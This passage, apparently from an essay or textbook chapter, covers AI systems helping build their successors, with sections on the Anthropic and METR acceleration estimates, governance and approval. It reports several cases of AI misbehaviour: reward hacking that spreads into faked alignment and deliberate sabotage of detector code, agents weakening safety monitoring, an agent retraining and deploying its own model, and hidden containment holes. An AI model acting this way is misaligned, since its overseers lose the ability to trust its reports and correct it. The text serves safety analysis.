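The hardest case is work that can't be judged properly using the anchor's labels. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 0.90, while one that reproduces the labelers' mistakes scores 1.00 and is chosen instead. Better work may also differ from anything in the anchor. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, acknowledge that evaluation is limited to what the anchor can measure. They suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives. Those objectives also need checking. For example, the adversarial pool rewards a reviewer for rejecting every paper in it, including any good ones.

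## Judging AI systems that help build their successors

An AI system can help build its successor without editing itself. AlphaEvolve did this for Gemini, the family of models it uses to write edits. Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices, using a kernel that splits each one into tiles. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average. Novikov and colleagues developed the rule on half of the matrix shapes they had collected and tested it on the other half. They report that it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

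The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23 ≈ 19% of its running time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps the whole only in proportion to that part's share of the time.

The saving feeds back into the search, because faster training helps Google build the next Gemini, which may write better edits. But the feedback is weak, since even if ten generations of Gemini each cut training time by a further 1%, training would still take 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the original time. The evaluator is also good, because a test can check the kernel's output against the correct product and a clock can measure its speed.

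Google's researchers have also used AlphaEvolve on Gemini's safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. Starting from a simple design, AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and the best possible probe. The researchers typically began with a small run and had to work out why results on held-out metrics lagged behind those on the metrics AlphaEvolve was optimizing. Even with the same access, the search needs stricter checks when its product will help judge a model, because a poor probe can let misuse of a later model go unnoticed, while a poor kernel wastes computing time.

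### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

Kernels are a small part of AI research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers much more of it. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic writes that its models cannot do this yet but might be able to sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

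In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

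A test with a fixed evaluator gives a clearer comparison between models. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't translate into faster training of real models.

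Claude agents have also done more open-ended research, including a project to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

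Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments when a researcher was about to go down an unproductive path and asked the models what to do instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because a Claude judge might favor Claude's suggestions, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already good. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that it doesn't favor Claude indiscriminately, but also that the result depends heavily on which moments are selected.

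### METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied the acceleration from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

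The public part of the analysis relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table compares progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
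| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models, which outsiders cannot test, raised the main estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

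METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, although factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

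The main weakness is that readers cannot check most of the argument. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe how important they were. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. All the published estimates concern well-specified tasks, where a benchmark is most likely to be a good evaluator.

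Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose better algorithms supplied a share s of earlier progress and growing compute supplied the rest. If compute keeps growing at the old rate and total progress doubles, algorithmic progress has to rise by a factor of

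(1 + s) / s.

This factor is 3 if s is one-half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × compute), labor has to rise by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Since new ideas become harder to find, she settles on roughly 10 times.

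This result depends on the assumed formula. If discovery were proportional to labor^0.75 × compute^0.25, tripling discovery would take only 4.3 times as much labor, not 9. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but Anthropic cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Who decides when a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when progress is at least partly plausibly due to automation and is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. She reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

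In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators, but this estimate is too uncertain to be evidence that the true figure is below two.

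METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An earlier METR review also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that risk was low but found the evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of it counted a missing answer as a negative one. In both cases, Anthropic set the criterion, collected the data and interpreted the result. METR could criticize the interpretation only because Anthropic gave it access.

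### When an evaluator's error becomes a disposition

In most of the searches described so far, the candidate was code, so a reviewer could look for the line that contained the exploit. When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the candidate is billions of weights. The model attempts a task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If a faulty test rewards cheating, training strengthens whatever led the model to cheat. The resulting tendency can affect tasks the evaluator never scored, and correcting the test doesn't remove it.

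MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either additional training documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks whose tests they knew were exploitable. One exploit ended the test program early with a signal that all tests had passed.

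The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of other misbehavior, which its training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In one test, the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking. It deliberately sabotaged the work 12% of the time, and the detectors it helped produce were 65% as effective as those made with a baseline model.

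Sabotage of this kind could pass a fault to a successor without copying any weights. If a company used the weakened detector while training its next model, more cheating would go unpunished, and the next model might learn the same tendency. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" describes a similar possibility, that rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies:

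- Preventing the model from cheating during training also prevented the wider misalignment.
- Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the final misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

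The last method, inoculation prompting, suggests that the behavior spreads because a model trained on human writing has learned to associate cheating with other wrongdoing. If the instructions permit an exploit, the model can use it without acting like a dishonest person. But inoculation limits only the spread to other behavior, and the score still doesn't measure the work people wanted.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the exploits and selected vulnerable tasks. A later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on how the training environment is designed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), further reinforcement learning did not correct agents' reward hacking in a set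 of simple test environments.

Another approach is to examine the training updates. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of weight changes shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions seen in clean training delayed the use of shortcuts on mathematical problems and better preserved performance. This approach partly replaces the readable record of edits that an auditor would have for code. But it requires a clean run for comparison, and shortcuts may still appear in a longer run.

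### An agent that replaced its own model

A company might not realize that an agent can change the model it runs on. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a controlled experiment in which the same model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application was giving wrong answers, and the researchers told the agent to make it handle users' requests correctly, but didn't mention training or replacing the model.

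The agent traced the problem to the shared model, trained a modified version and deployed it. This changed both the application and every future instance of the agent. It counts as self-modification by the definition used for the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems, although nobody had designed a self-improvement loop.

How often agents chose this course depended strongly on the model and its surroundings. They were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code contained an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement. Training was also a reasonable choice in this experiment, because the application had to translate requests into an invented query language and at first got none of them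 right. The results therefore identify risky conditions but don't show how often agents would do this in routine maintenance.

Modifying the model had effects beyond the repair. Irregular showed that a modified model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the modification removed a refusal the model had learned. Tests of the query language would not have detected either change.

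It can be reasonable to let an agent train models or to let it deploy them, but an agent with both permissions can replace itself. A team can separate the permissions by letting the agent propose a new model while another process tests it and a person approves its release. Monitoring also needs protection. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

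### Yudkowsky, Drexler and Clune on self-improvement

In a series of essays from 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that recursion changes the pace of progress. When people improve a technology, the human brains doing the work stay much the same. If an AI improves the algorithms that it uses to find improvements, each success can lead to more. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to k others, one improvement eventually produces a total of

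1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

when k is below 1. With k = 0.5 the total is 2, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. If k stays above 1, growth continues until something else limits it. Yudkowsky expected that a system of this kind would either run out of improvements or advance very quickly, because steady progress would require diminishing returns to offset the feedback almost exactly.

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving corresponds to a very small k, and the self-editing agents described earlier leveled off when their models and tasks stayed fixed. Anthropic's doubled rate of progress is better evidence for strong feedback. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the measurements cover one year of faster progress in a company where people still choose the research directions, so they can't show whether k would exceed 1 without those people.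 They are evidence that AI can speed up research substantially before it reaches full autonomy.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that separate AI services could automate each of the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing models, writing code and running tests. The whole research process would then improve itself without any single agent rewriting itself or pursuing long-term goals. People could keep control by deciding what the services work on and what to deploy.

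The evidence supports Drexler's claim that a self-modifying agent isn't necessary. AlphaEvolve is a separate service with a limited task, and Anthropic sped up while its staff continued to choose the goals. His argument gives less reason for confidence about safety, because services that look separate can share a model. At Anthropic, Claude writes code, reviews proposed changes to it and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. A disposition in the model's weights could affect all three tasks, so one service's approval of another's work is not fully independent evidence. In Irregular's experiment, sharing a model also meant that maintaining one service modified another. Drexler's arrangement would need separate permissions and judges with different weaknesses.

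Jeff Clune, a co-author of the Darwin Gödel Machine, argued for building such systems in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He observed that in machine learning, learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones as computing power grows. He proposed that networks, learning algorithms and training environments should be learned too, and thought this might be the fastest route to general AI. He also saw a particular danger in this approach, because people would understand the resulting systems less well than ones they had designed themselves.

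The learning rule discovered by Oh and colleagues and the improved meta agents of Hyperagents fit the pattern Clune describes. But the pattern has limits, because the agents' own rules for choosing parents did no better than the researchers' fixed rule. Safety is another reason to study small self-improving systems. Researchers learned how agent 114 cheated because they had confined the system and kept every edit. This supports experiments with readable code and a stored lineage, but it is less reassuring about systems that train new weights, because their changes are much harder to interpret.

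### Who approves a successor

The reviewer's inventory also applies to a company that uses earlier models to help develop new ones. OpenAI is a useful example because it has published rules for several stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to users. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage.

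Other documents describe who makes the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers related legal requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes who can propose changes to the framework and reports that outside evaluators test safeguards.

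| Question | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|
| What can a model reach during training? | A sandbox without live internet access |
| What can stop a training job? | Automatic monitoring if a model reaches the internet, or a halt order that stops its output within 35 seconds |
| Who tests the containment? | OpenAI's strongest models, continually |
| Who can propose changes to the governance framework? | Senior leaders, among them the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and information security |
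| Who recommends safeguards? | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves them? | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who oversees the decision? | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

Under these arrangements, people still decide whether to approve a successor, but they rely on evidence that AI systems may have helped produce. If a strong model finds a hole in the containment, engineers can verify it. A report of no holes is weaker evidence, because the model may have missed one or, like the saboteur in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, chosen not to reveal it. People or unrelated systems should therefore plant some known holes and check whether the model reports them.

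The inventory also has to cover the tests used for each approval. A reviewer should find out who can edit them, whether the new model or its predecessors wrote any of them, and whether their contents have entered the training data. The team that trains the model needs some tests to guide its work, but another group should keep a held-out test to decide whether to release the model. That group should replace the test once the training team has acted on its results.

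The judges need similar separation from the candidate. A predecessor that grades the candidate's tests may share its faults, because the two models had similar training. Human experts should label a sample of the candidate's actual work. The sample should include long agentic tasks, because the model in Anthropic's experiment behaved well in chats while sabotaging code. The group that approves the successor should receive these labels directly, along with any failed tests and any changes to the criteria since the previous model.

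Approval should start before a model is finished, because training can give it a disposition long before anyone considers deploying it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it has not yet reached its goal of full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence.

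If a reviewer finds during such a run that a test has been rewarding cheating, halting the run stops the model's output but doesn't undo what it has already learned. The company then needs a stored copy of the weights from before the cheating began. To choose the right copy, it also needs records of which tests were in use at each stage and how the model passed them.
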